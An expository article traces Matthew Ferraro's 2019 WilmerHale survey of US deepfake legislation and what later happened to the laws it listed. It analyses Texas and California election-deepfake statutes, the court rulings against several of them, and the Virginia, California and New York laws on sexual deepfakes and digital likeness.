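# Matthew F. Ferraro's 2019 Survey of US Deepfake Legislation and What Became of the Laws It Listed

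## The 2019 survey, its follow-ups and its readers

*Deepfake Legislation: A Nationwide Survey* is a guide to American bills and laws on manipulated media. Matthew F. Ferraro wrote it while he was a senior associate at the law firm WilmerHale, which published it on 25 September 2019. At the time, Virginia and Texas had laws in force against particular uses of deepfakes, California's legislature had just sent an election bill to the governor, and Congress had not yet enacted any deepfake legislation.

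### Deepfakes and the lawmakers

Ferraro defined deepfakes as "false yet highly realistic artificial intelligence-created video, audio and text"; other definitions add still images. The word combines "deep learning", a way of training layered computer networks on large sets of examples, with "fake". Langa's *Deepfakes, Real Consequences* (2021), a student note in the *Boston University Law Review*, describes how two artists and their technical partners made a fake Mark Zuckerberg in 2019. They trained an algorithm for 12 to 24 hours on scenes of Zuckerberg's face lasting 20 to 45 seconds. The algorithm then analyzed footage of a voice actor and rebuilt the frames so that Zuckerberg's face moved like the actor's. A newer method, the generative adversarial network, pairs two networks. One produces fakes and the other is trained to tell them from real examples, with feedback from each round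 improving the first.

A cheapfake needs no AI. Somebody slows a video down or cuts it misleadingly with ordinary editing tools.

The technology first reached a wide public through pornography. In 2017, as the security company Malwarebytes recounted in *Rules on deepfakes take hold in the US* (2020), a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting clips that put famous actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Reddit banned the forums for these clips in 2018, but people kept making more of them. That year the comedian Jordan Peele voiced a manipulated video of Barack Obama as a warning, and three members of the House of Representatives asked the Director of National Intelligence to review the threat. In 2019 somebody slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, so that she seemed drunk, and more than two million people watched it on Facebook. The video was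 a cheapfake, but it did as much as any true deepfake to bring the subject to legislators' attention.

Companies also had reason to worry about fraud. In March 2019 a caller imitating a German chief executive persuaded the head of a British energy firm to wire $243,000 to a supposed supplier. The firm's insurer blamed AI voice software, though Ferraro, Chipman and Preston (2020), in *Identifying the Legal and Business Risks of Disinformation and Deepfakes*, noted that no third party had ruled out a good human mimic. The startup Deeptrace counted 7,964 deepfake videos online at the start of 2019 and 14,678 nine months later, figures repeated in LexisNexis' *Deepfakes Emerging Issue in State Legislatures* (2021). Deeptrace classed 96 percent of the videos as pornographic. Politicians talked mostly about elections and foreign enemies, not the harm that had been documented.

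### Ferraro and the client alert

Ferraro worked in intelligence before he surveyed deepfake legislation. The news site CyberScoop identified him as a former CIA officer in *Deepfake laws emerge as harassment, security threats come into focus*, and the author note to his *Through A Straw Darkly* (2020) describes him as an attorney and former US intelligence officer. At WilmerHale he advised clients on national security, cybersecurity and crisis management, and by March 2020 he had been promoted from senior associate to counsel. In February 2019, before the survey, he and his colleague Jason Chipman wrote in the *Washington Post* about disinformation against businesses.

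The survey is a client alert, a short public paper in which a law firm tells clients about a legal development. Alerts are free to read, advertise the firm's knowledge and create no lawyer-client relationship. WilmerHale's standard notice, as printed on the March 2020 paper about business risks, disclaims "any undertaking to keep recipients advised of all legal developments", so a reader who kept a copy of the survey had no promise that anyone would correct it.

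### Scope and arrangement

WilmerHale described the survey as covering "all pending and adopted legislation" in the field, federal and state. This was a large claim but a feasible one, because there were few bills to cover. In January 2020, Malwarebytes, in *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US* (2020), put the total at roughly a dozen state and federal bills over the previous twelve months.

Footnotes in later publications establish most of the survey's order. Langa cites it by part number, and Ferraro cites it by page in both the March 2020 paper and WilmerHale's alert of 23 December 2019, *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law*. The alert's footnotes survive in the copy on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' papers.

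| Part | Jurisdiction | Pages | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Congress | up to about 10 | Part number from Langa; pages inferred |
| II | California | 10–12 | Pages from Ferraro; part number inferred |
| III | Massachusetts | between 12 and 14 | Part number from Langa; pages inferred |
| IV | New York | between 12 and 14 | Wholly inferred |
| V | Texas | 14–15 | Langa and Ferraro |
| VI | Virginia | 15–16 | Langa and Ferraro |

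The states whose places are certain are in alphabetical order, which puts California second. New York's place is a weaker inference because many states fall between Massachusetts and Texas in the alphabet, but New York is the one known to have had a relevant bill pending at the time. If the page numbers are a fair guide, the section on Congress and any introduction took up more than half of the paper, although no federal deepfake law yet existed.

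Ferraro arranged the survey by jurisdiction. This order suits a lawyer whose client does business in a particular state, but it also separates similar laws. For example, the Texas election law came several pages after California's election bill, which appeared alongside a bill on pornography.

The same material can also be sorted by purpose (elections, pornography and likeness, disclosure and study), though Ferraro did not order it that way. An earlier WilmerHale alert, *Bipartisan Group of Legislators Unveils Bill to Address Threat of "Deepfake" Videos* (2 July 2019), partly supports this grouping. It covers a bill that would order a government report, and it describes the other pending proposals by what they would do: make malicious deepfakes a crime, penalize the use of a person's likeness without consent, or require a label. It does not treat elections as a separate class. But Ferraro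 came close to a purpose-based scheme in September 2019, when he told Route Fifty, for *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019), that legislators would probably write bills against particular conduct, "like creating pornography of a non-consenting person or disrupting elections", rather than against the technology itself.

Laws with different purposes use different terms. In election law, the key term is often actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Nonconsensual deepfake pornography is sexual imagery that falsely depicts a real person who did not agree to it. Some statutes impose criminal penalties for it, and others create a private right of action, which lets the injured person sue. Performers rely on the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. They worry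 about digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses that can pass for the performer. A disclosure bill requires manipulated media to carry a label or watermark. A study bill orders reports or research but prohibits nothing. Congress has often passed study provisions as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law.

### Three months later

The survey began to go out of date almost at once. In October 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of the California bills Ferraro had described on pages 10 to 12. The Senate passed one study bill on 24 October, and the House passed another on 9 December. On 20 December, 86 days after the survey was published, President Trump signed the first federal deepfake provisions as part of the NDAA.

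Ferraro followed events in a series of separate papers. The July alert and *Texas Law Could Signal More State, Federal Deepfake Bans* came before the survey. In the latter, an article of 6 September 2019 for the legal news service Law360, he predicted that other states and Congress might adopt comparable measures within a year. He wrote the December 2019 alert with Chipman and Stephen Preston. They explained the new federal provisions, ended with a short account of the state laws, which by then included California's, and referred readers to the September survey for the bills still in committee.

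In the paper of 12 March 2020, Ferraro and his two co-authors described eleven kinds of risk to companies, including extortion, insurance fraud and falsified court evidence. They then listed the legal claims a victim might bring and recommended seven precautions. Most of those claims rested on older law, such as defamation and trademark, and the new deepfake statutes added to them. The list is a useful corrective to any survey of deepfake bills, because victims in states without a deepfake law could still use other laws.

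On 4 April Ferraro published *Through A Straw Darkly*, an essay on a New York University conference. At the conference, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared focusing on deepfakes to "looking through a straw", since false stories and low-tech deceptions also do harm. In July 2020 Ferraro, Chipman and Preston published *The Federal "Deepfakes" Law*, a journal article on the same provisions as the December alert.

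The last pieces covered New York and Congress. On 17 December 2020, WilmerHale published *New York's Right to Publicity and Deepfakes Law Breaks New Ground* (2020) to tell clients about a statute that Governor Andrew Cuomo had signed on 30 November. Twelve days later, Ferraro's article for *The Hill*, *Congress's deepening interest in deepfakes* (2020), discussed two federal bills that would require reports and research. He thought the bills' requests for recommendations could be a first step toward federal regulation. In early 2021, Ferraro and Tompros (2021) published the New York piece under the same title in a journal for computer and internet lawyers.

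Each of these papers covered a single law, a pair of bills or a business problem. None updated the state-by-state list, and WilmerHale seems never to have published a revised edition of the survey. In March 2020 Ferraro and his co-authors still cited the September 2019 text in a footnote on California's laws, although it was written before the governor signed them.

### Who used it

The clearest outside use of the survey is Langa's. Early in his note he says he will concentrate on elections and national security rather than survey the field, and he relies on Ferraro for much of the rest. He cites the survey in five footnotes (73, 74, 85, 93 and 96), drawing on it for a description of the broadest federal bill as aimed at "the full gamut of deepfake harms", a summary of the Massachusetts bill, background on Texas and Virginia, and a list of the federal study bills. He sensibly takes the wording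 of statutes from the codes and bills themselves, which kept most of his account current. He knew, for instance, that New York had enacted its law and that a second California election bill had died.

Three passages in the note show the risks of relying on a snapshot, though it is not clear that the survey caused all three problems. In the first, on state election bills, Langa wrote in 2021 that Texas and California were "the only states to propose or enact" laws against election deepfakes. Judging by the survey's known contents, that would have been a fair statement in September 2019. But on 16 January 2020, Maryland legislators introduced a bill covering deepfakes published online within 90 days of an election, as Malwarebytes reported a week later. In June 2021 LexisNexis named three more bills, two in Illinois that had already failed and one pending in New Jersey, but gave no dates of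 introduction, so Maryland's is the only firm counterexample. Langa cited the survey in this sentence only as a description of the Texas law. He may have taken the word "only" from it or simply missed the Maryland bill.

Langa's footnote on Congress is more closely tied to the survey. Citing part I, he lists bills that "would require" various reports, including one from the Director of National Intelligence on the national security effects of deepfakes. The NDAA had made a report of that kind mandatory in December 2019, but the footnote still describes it as a proposal, as Ferraro's survey had.

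Langa makes a different kind of error about Virginia, presenting the state's pornography law as a response to software that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes. He cites the survey's passage on one such app, DeepNude. Virginia's lawmakers passed the law in March 2019, but according to Malwarebytes, DeepNude came to light that summer, less than a week before the law took effect. The app may have added to concern about such images, but it could not have prompted the vote. The few words Langa quotes do not show whether he or Ferraro drew the connection.

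*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) introduces the federal provisions in words very close to those of WilmerHale's December 2019 alert on the NDAA, including the phrase "first federal law related to deepfakes". It probably draws on the alert, either directly or through another source. This is evidence that the alert influenced later writing, but not that the survey did.

Route Fifty interviewed Ferraro shortly before the survey appeared, Malwarebytes twice in January 2020, and CyberScoop in January 2021, but none of the four articles mentions the survey in its text. In the interviews, Ferraro doubted that Texas would prosecute many people and thought its legislators were mainly trying to declare the behavior wrong. He praised the speed of Congress and the states, and called the variety of state laws an example of the "laboratories of democracy". He was more doubtful about regulating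 cheapfakes, because ordinary broadcast interviews contain many cuts, and a statute broad enough to cover every misleading edit could also cover those.

Others in the same Malwarebytes articles did not share Ferraro's satisfaction. The ACLU warned that California's election bill would lead to malicious lawsuits and suppressed speech. Adam Dodge, who founded a nonprofit against technology-enabled abuse, complained that half of the existing deepfake laws did nothing about pornography, which made up 96 percent of deepfake material.

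### Trackers and totals

Ferraro's survey described a dozen bills in about sixteen pages. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analyzed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024, which would take more than 400 pages to describe in the same detail. Databases and academic studies now catalog the legislation instead. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, launched a tracker of state deepfake legislation in June 2024 and published its second yearly review, *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report*, in July 2025. *Deepfakes and the Law*, a 50-state analysis by DU CAID, reports more than 400 state bills since 2019.

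Other compilers cover only part of the field. Public Citizen's *Tracker* covers only election deepfakes. Wangen (2024) did not try to list every state's law in *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation*, a memorandum for a Wyoming legislative committee, and found enacted statutes in two contexts, campaign materials and explicit content shared without consent. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo likewise report that most bills concern politics or sexual material. Ferraro's 2019 forecast that legislators would target conduct has held up well.

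The totals disagree largely because some compilers count bills, some count laws and some count states. At the start of 2020 the country had four state deepfake laws in three states, because California had passed two. A proposal that expires and returns in the next session, as New York's did, can be counted twice in a tally of bills. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's figure of 48 states includes those that had only introduced a bill. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating the Patchwork of Federal and State AI Deepfake Laws* counts enactments and lists Michigan as the 47th state, in August 2025. It describes Alaska, Missouri and New Mexico as still lacking a "comprehensive" law, though they may have narrower ones. National Law Review's *Deepfakes-as-a-Service Meets State Laws* (2026) gives 46 states, five months later, but starts its count in 2022, so it would omit a state that had legislated only before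 then.

The totals also depend on how one defines deepfake legislation. In its 2021 article, LexisNexis found four states with current bills that used the word "deepfake" and at least six with bills on the subject. Georgia's legislature had enacted one that covered a "falsely created videographic or still image" and never used the word. The state totals also exclude federal legislation, to which Ferraro had given the largest share of his pages. Congress's TAKE IT DOWN Act, on nonconsensual sexual images, became law in May 2025.

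## Election deepfakes: Texas and California

Texas and California passed the first two American laws against election deepfakes. Texas made it a crime to produce one, while California let the candidate shown in a deepfake sue whoever distributed it. The Texas law took effect on 1 September 2019, and Ferraro used it as the lead example in his Law360 article five days later, according to WilmerHale's summary.

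### The two statutes

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* added the offense to the state's Election Code in two short subsections. California's AB 730 is longer, and Langa found its definitions and exceptions substantially more detailed.

| Element | Texas SB 751 | California AB 730 |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Video | Images, audio and video |
| Falsity | Appears to show a real person performing an action that did not occur | Would seem authentic to a reasonable person and leave a fundamentally different impression from the original |
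| Conduct | Creating the video and causing its publication or distribution | Distributing the media |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Actual malice, and intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter |
| Period | Within 30 days of an election | Within 60 days of an election |
| Exemptions | None | Media labeled as manipulated; satire and parody |
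| Who acts | A prosecutor | The candidate depicted |
| Consequence | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | Court orders and damages |

The Texas law applies only to a person who both creates the video and causes its publication. Reposting someone else's fake is therefore not an offense, although WilmerHale's summary describes the law as a ban on publication or distribution. California's law covers anyone who distributes a fake, but its actual malice requirement generally protects a voter who shares one believing it is real.

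The two laws also treat labels differently. On 1 October 2020 Phil Ehr, a Democratic candidate for the House, published an advertisement with a deepfake of the opponent, Matt Gaetz, saying "Obama is way cooler than me". Ehr appeared at the end to say the footage was fake. The race was in Florida, so neither law governed it, but the advertisement shows how they differ. In California, Ehr would have relied on the exemptions for labeled media and parody. Texas has no such exemptions, so Ehr would have argued there that the advertisement was not intended to deceive anybody. It also came out 33 days before the election, three days too early for the Texas law to apply.

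California considered a criminal law as well. AB 1280, which Langa also describes, would have punished anyone who prepared a deepfake without the depicted person's consent in order to deceive voters within 60 days of an election. It failed in committee in February 2020.

### The slowed Pelosi video

The slowed video of Nancy Pelosi helped to prompt AB 730, but neither statute would have covered it when it spread in May 2019. Both laws took effect later, and Pelosi's next general election was almost eighteen months away. The same clip would have fallen within both laws' time limits if somebody had released it in mid-October 2020.

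A Texas case would have depended on how a court read the phrase "performing an action that did not occur in reality", which the rest of the definition does not clarify. Pelosi gave the speech and spoke every word in the clip, but did not slur them. A prosecutor would argue that the slurring was an action that never happened. The defense would answer that the action was the speech, which did happen.

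Texas's "deep fake" offense can apply to a cheapfake, so the defense could not rely on the absence of AI. An earlier Senate draft, *S.B. No. 751*, covered only a video "created with artificial intelligence". A House committee's version, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 751*, left those words out, and so did the final law.

AB 730 applies to the clip more easily. A reasonable person could mistake the footage for an authentic recording, and would get a very different impression of Pelosi than from the original. The person who slowed it down knew that it was misleading, which would be strong evidence of actual malice. Pelosi could have sued that person, if anyone could identify them, but probably not most of the people who shared the video.

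California's definition is broad enough to cover the Pelosi video, but that breadth also creates the problem Ferraro raised about ordinary broadcast editing. If a news producer trimmed a candidate's long answer to its harshest sentence, the clip would look authentic, and a viewer who had heard the whole answer might understand it quite differently. The clip would therefore arguably meet both parts of the definition. The producer would then have to rely on the state-of-mind requirements for protection, and a court would have to infer intent from editing choices. A candidate could at least start a lawsuit on that basis.

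Facebook adopted a narrower rule in January 2020. Its policy, which Langa quotes, banned manipulated video only if AI had produced it and it would mislead people into thinking the subject had said something they hadn't. The policy also exempted video edited only to omit words or change their order. This protected the news producer, but the policy also allowed the Pelosi video. A rule that requires AI is easier to apply, but it doesn't cover cheapfakes.

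### The free-speech argument

The ACLU had objected to California's bill. In June 2019, when Congress was considering its own bills, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, objected more broadly. It argued that companies should moderate their own sites and that hastily written statutes would lead to "de facto government regulation of speech".

Langa's reply rests on *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors. A plurality of the justices held that falsity alone does not strip a statement of First Amendment protection, but they allowed for laws against lies that cause a "legally cognizable harm", provided that the restriction has a direct causal link to the injury. Langa therefore proposed a sliding scale, on which a court would weigh the speaker's intent and the fake's believability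 and persuasiveness against its value as parody or public debate. A deepfake would then probably lose protection if it actually deceived viewers and its maker intended it to sway their votes.

Langa thought California's definition came close to this standard, because it required a fake to be believable and persuasive. The time limits also helped, because they left people free to use deepfakes for most of the year and applied when a candidate had the least time to rebut one.

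The argument's weak point is that the *Alvarez* plurality's examples of punishable lies, such as perjury, false statements to government officials and impersonation of officials, differ from lies told to voters about a candidate, whose harm is much harder to trace. Langa also accepted that a content-based restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, which few laws do. Under that test, the government must show that it is pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

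### California's second attempt

AB 730 was originally set to expire on 1 January 2023, but in 2022 the legislature extended it to 1 January 2027. On 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two more ambitious laws.

AB 2839 went well beyond AB 730. It covered fakes of elected officials, election officials and voting equipment as well as candidates, and it applied from 120 days before an election. Any recipient of a fake could sue, and satire needed a label. AB 2655 would have required large online platforms to block or remove deceptive material about candidates. Both laws still covered media made without AI. AB 2839's definition included "digitally created or modified" media, so a slowed recording could qualify.

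In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it a parody. Newsom publicly denounced the video and endorsed laws against such material. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that its lawyers sued on Kohls's behalf within minutes of the signing.

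On 2 October 2024, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). California did not appeal. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert later joined the case. On 29 August 2025, Mendez ruled for Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

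Mendez first addressed the law's selectivity. The law applied to certain political subjects and punished fakes that might harm a candidate, but not flattering ones. It let candidates post labeled fakes of themselves but set stricter rules for other speakers. Mendez held that these distinctions triggered strict scrutiny.

California replied that the law resembled long-accepted limits on defamation and fraud. Mendez disagreed because AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to cause harm, whereas fraud requires reliance and actual injury. Defamation law also allows only the people harmed to sue. Mendez read *Alvarez* to mean that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" voters was not enough to remove protection, nearly the opposite of what Langa had hoped to draw from the case.

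Judge Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest. The state's evidence included robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary that used a fake Joe Biden voice to discourage people from voting. But he found the law broader than necessary. He listed several narrower options, including a ban on false statements about when and where to vote, a law against lies that actually cause voter intimidation, and a rule that only candidates harmed by a fake could sue. Existing claims for defamation, breach of privacy and copyright infringement were also available.

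The two sides' experts disagreed about whether corrections could counter political deepfakes without the law. California's expert testified that such deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, and to the chatbot Grok. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic (2025) had also argued that counter-speech was insufficient, in a brief it wrote for the Electronic Privacy Information Center in support of the law. Mendez sided with the plaintiffs.

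This is the least convincing part of the ruling, since a correction is of little use if it arrives after the vote. But that argument supports a short restriction, such as Texas's 30 days, much better than a four-month one.

Mendez also rejected the labeling requirement for satire. At the required size, the label would have filled the screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He refused to save the requirement by removing only the size rule, because the state would then have required labels on satire but not on fakes intended to deceive.

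Mendez also found the law too vague. Whether a fake harms a candidate can depend on who watches it, because a clip that offends one group of voters may please another. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris parody was illegal.

AB 730 avoids some of these faults. Only the depicted candidate can sue, satire needs no label, and the law covers attempts to trick people into voting for a candidate as well as against one. This makes it closer to the narrower law that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California described. But it still singles out speech about candidates, so California would probably have to defend it under strict scrutiny and explain why defamation law is not enough.

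### The platform law on appeal

Mendez granted judgment against AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He ruled on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

California appealed in September 2025 and asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate the law. X and the other challengers answered in March. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, X relied on Section 230, while Kohls, The Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble added that the law violated the First Amendment. They also argued that California had not shown that such content had ever deceived "a single voter". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's timeline lists no decision after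 those briefs.

The appeal may not settle whether states can punish people who make or share election deepfakes. If the Ninth Circuit affirms on Section 230 alone, its ruling will cover only what states can demand of platforms.

### Other states

Courts elsewhere have mostly been skeptical of election deepfake laws, though Minnesota is a partial exception. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged that state's law in September 2024. The district judge refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025, finding that the law didn't cover Kohls's labeled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue. They appealed to the Eighth Circuit. Kohls won in California because Mendez thought that state's law did cover his videos. The Babylon Bee won a ruling against Hawaii's election deepfake law.

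The closest Texas ruling concerns Section 255.004(b), which sits just above the deepfake offense and prohibits misrepresenting the source of a campaign message. As TCPAWorld's *Texas Did It First* (2024) points out, a Texas appeals court held that provision unconstitutional in 2023, in *Ex parte Stafford*. The state's highest criminal court affirmed the decision in 2024. Both offenses require intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and *Stafford* shows that this requirement alone does not make a law constitutional. The ruling does not strike down the deepfake offense, which also requires a deceptive video and has a 30-day limit.

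A 2025 Texas bill, *relating to criminal offenses for creating and distributing certain misleading images*, would have extended the offense to images and to people who cause someone else to create a fake. It would also have added a lesser misdemeanor.

The most recent ruling comes from Montana, where a 2025 law prohibits campaigners from using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices opened an investigation. The committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, then sued.

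On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against them, which let them run their general-election advertising, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. The commissioner had already announced that the candidates' complaints would be dismissed. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that Watters held that this did not end the case and found, much as Mendez had, that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

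The Montana and AB 2839 orders protect only the people who sued. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court's 2025 decision restricting injunctions that protect people beyond the plaintiffs. Satirists outside those cases can still make the same strong argument in court.

### Enforcement

There are few known examples of these laws being used against anyone. In 2019 Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, cited the new Texas offense in a complaint about an opponent's advertisement. Two years later, Langa knew of no final legal outcome under any of the state deepfake laws in the note. The Montana complaints led to an official investigation but ended in an injunction against the state.

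The best-known prosecution over an election deepfake used older laws. New Hampshire charged Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls, with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission had separately fined him $6 million.

The laws may have an effect even though there have been few prosecutions. A campaign might abandon a deepfake on its lawyer's advice, and nobody outside would know. People might also decide not to publish lawful satire, as the ACLU feared, and that would be just as hard to detect.

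Legislatures have kept passing these laws anyway. By July 2025, 28 states had rules on election deepfakes. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka found no federal rules governing AI in elections and no consensus among the states, so a national campaign still had to check its advertisements state by state.

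## Pornography and digital likeness: Virginia, California and New York

Virginia's law against nonconsensual deepfake pornography, the first in the country, took effect in July 2019, almost three months before Ferraro's survey appeared. Governor Newsom signed California's law in October 2019, and New York's followed in 2020.

These laws dealt with pornographic deepfakes, which made up 96 percent of the deepfake videos Deeptrace counted in 2019 and 98 percent in a 2023 count cited by Mohlin (2025) in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*. Of the first four state laws, only Virginia's and California's AB 602 covered them, which prompted Adam Dodge's complaint. Still images, which Deeptrace did not count, soon became a large problem too. In October 2020, as Ferraro and Tompros noted, researchers reported on a free app that had produced realistic nudes of nearly 700,000 women without their knowledge.

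### Virginia's crime and California's lawsuit

Virginia already punished people who shared intimate images without permission, and HB 2678 extended that crime to any "falsely created videographic or still image". The law covers a crude Photoshop edit as well as a deepfake, but it applies only if the person who shares or sells the image acts maliciously and intends to "coerce, harass, or intimidate" the person shown. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $2,500 fine. Dodge approved of building on the existing crime.

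The DeepNude app shut down within hours of the first article about it. Virginia's law would have done little about the app, because it punishes people who share or sell images, not people who supply the tool used to make them.

California's AB 602 lets the victim sue. Mirell and Geller (2019), in *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes*, explained that the state's older laws on intimate images were written for genuine pictures. The two lawyers had helped get the bill passed through their legal analysis for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. AB 602 protects anyone who appears, "as a result of digitization", to give a performance they never gave. Someone who makes and posts such material is liable if they reasonably should have known that the person had not consented, while someone who only passes it on is liable only if they actually knew.

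A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages, which do not require proof of financial loss. The 2019 text set them at $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Mirell and Geller pointed out that the upper limits match those for copyright infringement. Courts can also order the defendant to stop, and award punitive damages and legal fees. The law exempts newsworthy material and constitutionally protected commentary, but labeling the image as unauthorized is not a defense.

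Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, thought both of California's 2019 deepfake laws were constitutional because such fakes offered "nothing useful to public discourse". This argument is much easier to defend for a fake nude than for a mock campaign advertisement. The injury from a fake nude is also easier to identify, since it doesn't require predicting how voters will react.

### A fake nude of a colleague

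Suppose an office worker makes a fake nude photograph of a colleague and posts it online as a joke. The worker makes no threat and asks for nothing.

In Virginia, a prosecutor would have to prove malice and an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. If the worker's only motive was amusement, the charge should fail, however much the colleague suffers. The prosecutor could argue that the joke was itself harassment, and would have a better case if the worker had sent the picture to the colleague or posted it again after a complaint. A single post in a forum the colleague never visits would be much weaker evidence. Mirell and Geller expected this difficulty, though they thought a criminal law probably needed such requirements.

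In California, the worker's liability would not depend on whether the image was meant as a joke. The colleague would need to show that the worker made and posted the image and should have known the colleague had not consented, which would be hard to deny because the worker invented the nude. Ferraro and Tompros describe AB 602 as covering photographs as well as videos, so the colleague could collect at least $1,500 without proving any financial loss. Motive would affect only the amount, because the higher limit requires malice.

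The colleague would probably win a lawsuit in California, while the worker would probably go unpunished in Virginia. But the California victim has to find a lawyer and, if the post is anonymous, work out who to sue, without the police resources available in a criminal case. Mohlin adds that lawsuits are slow, expensive and often retraumatizing, and that a defendant may have no money to pay damages.

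### New York's law for performers and victims

New York's law began as an attempt to protect performers. Bills in 2017 and 2018 would have created a right over a person's digital replica, lasting 40 years after death. Disney, NBCUniversal, Viacom and Warner Brothers objected that this right would restrict biographical films and other portrayals of real people. Disney had obtained permission from Peter Cushing's estate to recreate the late actor in a *Star Wars* film, but a law requiring permission would let an estate block a project. SAG-AFTRA replied that performers should not have to "endure years of costly litigation" to protect their livelihoods.

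Legislators rewrote the bill and passed it unanimously in 2020. Ferraro and Tompros explain that the version that took effect on 29 May 2021 has two rules about the dead. One prohibits commercial use of a deceased person's name, voice or likeness without the heirs' consent. This protection lasts for 40 years and covers anyone who was living in New York at death and whose likeness had commercial value. However, the heirs must register their claim with the state before they can enforce it.

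The other rule covers digital replicas of professional performers. Nobody may use one as a fictional character in a scripted film, or for a live musical performance, if the public is likely to think that the rights holder authorized it. A "conspicuous disclaimer" removes that liability, so a studio could apparently cast a dead actor over the family's objections if it clearly stated that the use was unauthorized. The rule also has exceptions for parody, criticism, education and news.

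The final law also lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. As in California, the defendant's motive doesn't matter, so the colleague would have a good case in New York too. Consent must be in writing. A victim can seek damages, legal fees and a court order. The deadline to sue is three years from publication or one year from discovering the image, whichever is later. The law exempts material of legitimate public concern, but not if the person's fame is the only reason for interest in it.

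A disclaimer does not help the maker of a sexual deepfake. The difference makes sense because a studio's disclaimer corrects the false impression that the heirs approved, but a fake nude can humiliate somebody even if every viewer knows it is fake. As Dodge told Malwarebytes, "the people watching those videos don't care that they're fake".

New York gave victims of sexual deepfakes a right to sue before it made such images of adults a crime. Between 2019 and 2021, more than a dozen New York women discovered sexual videos with their faces on other people's bodies. Mohlin recounts that a former classmate, Patrick Carey, had made them from social media photographs and posted them with the women's names, addresses and phone numbers. No state criminal law then covered such images of adults. Prosecutors could charge Carey under the laws on child sexual abuse material only because they found one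 video of an underage victim.

Other lawmakers have extended protection to living performers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voices to the state's right of publicity to address AI imitations of singers. The NO FAKES bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a federal right over digital replicas.

### Gaps in the state laws

By July 2025, 45 states had laws on sexual deepfakes. A Public Citizen tracker of these laws shows 46 by 20 October. Mississippi and West Virginia protected only minors, while Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio had enacted none. *Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026) covers only criminal laws but includes other subjects, such as elections and fraud. It found 89 laws in 41 states between January 2018 and May 2025, with large differences in definitions and scope.

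Mohlin shows how a definition can leave victims unprotected. Texas's original crime covered only a "deep fake video" made "with the intent to deceive", so it missed still images, and a defendant could have argued that a video openly labeled as fake deceived nobody. Texas has since amended the definition. Delaware's law names generative adversarial networks, although newer image generators mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. The phrase "or other digital technology" keeps the law from becoming obsolete. Mohlin recommends defining the crime by what the image shows, regardless of how it was made, and rejecting disclaimers as a defense.

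Laws that punish only sharing also do not cover someone who shows a victim a fake and threatens to publish it but never does. Extortion laws may apply if the threat comes with a demand, but they are harder to apply if it is made only to frighten the victim.

A more disputed gap is private creation, since the laws of Virginia, California and New York all depend on somebody sharing the material. The Regulatory Review's *Reckoning With the Rise of Deepfakes* summarizes an article by Clare McGlynn and Rüya Toparlak, who argue that making a sexual deepfake is a "new voyeurism" that wrongs the person depicted even if nobody else sees it and the person never finds out.

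American courts may be reluctant to uphold a law against making deepfakes in private. In August 2026, a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Deepfakes depict real people, so the ruling does not settle whether a state could punish someone for making them.

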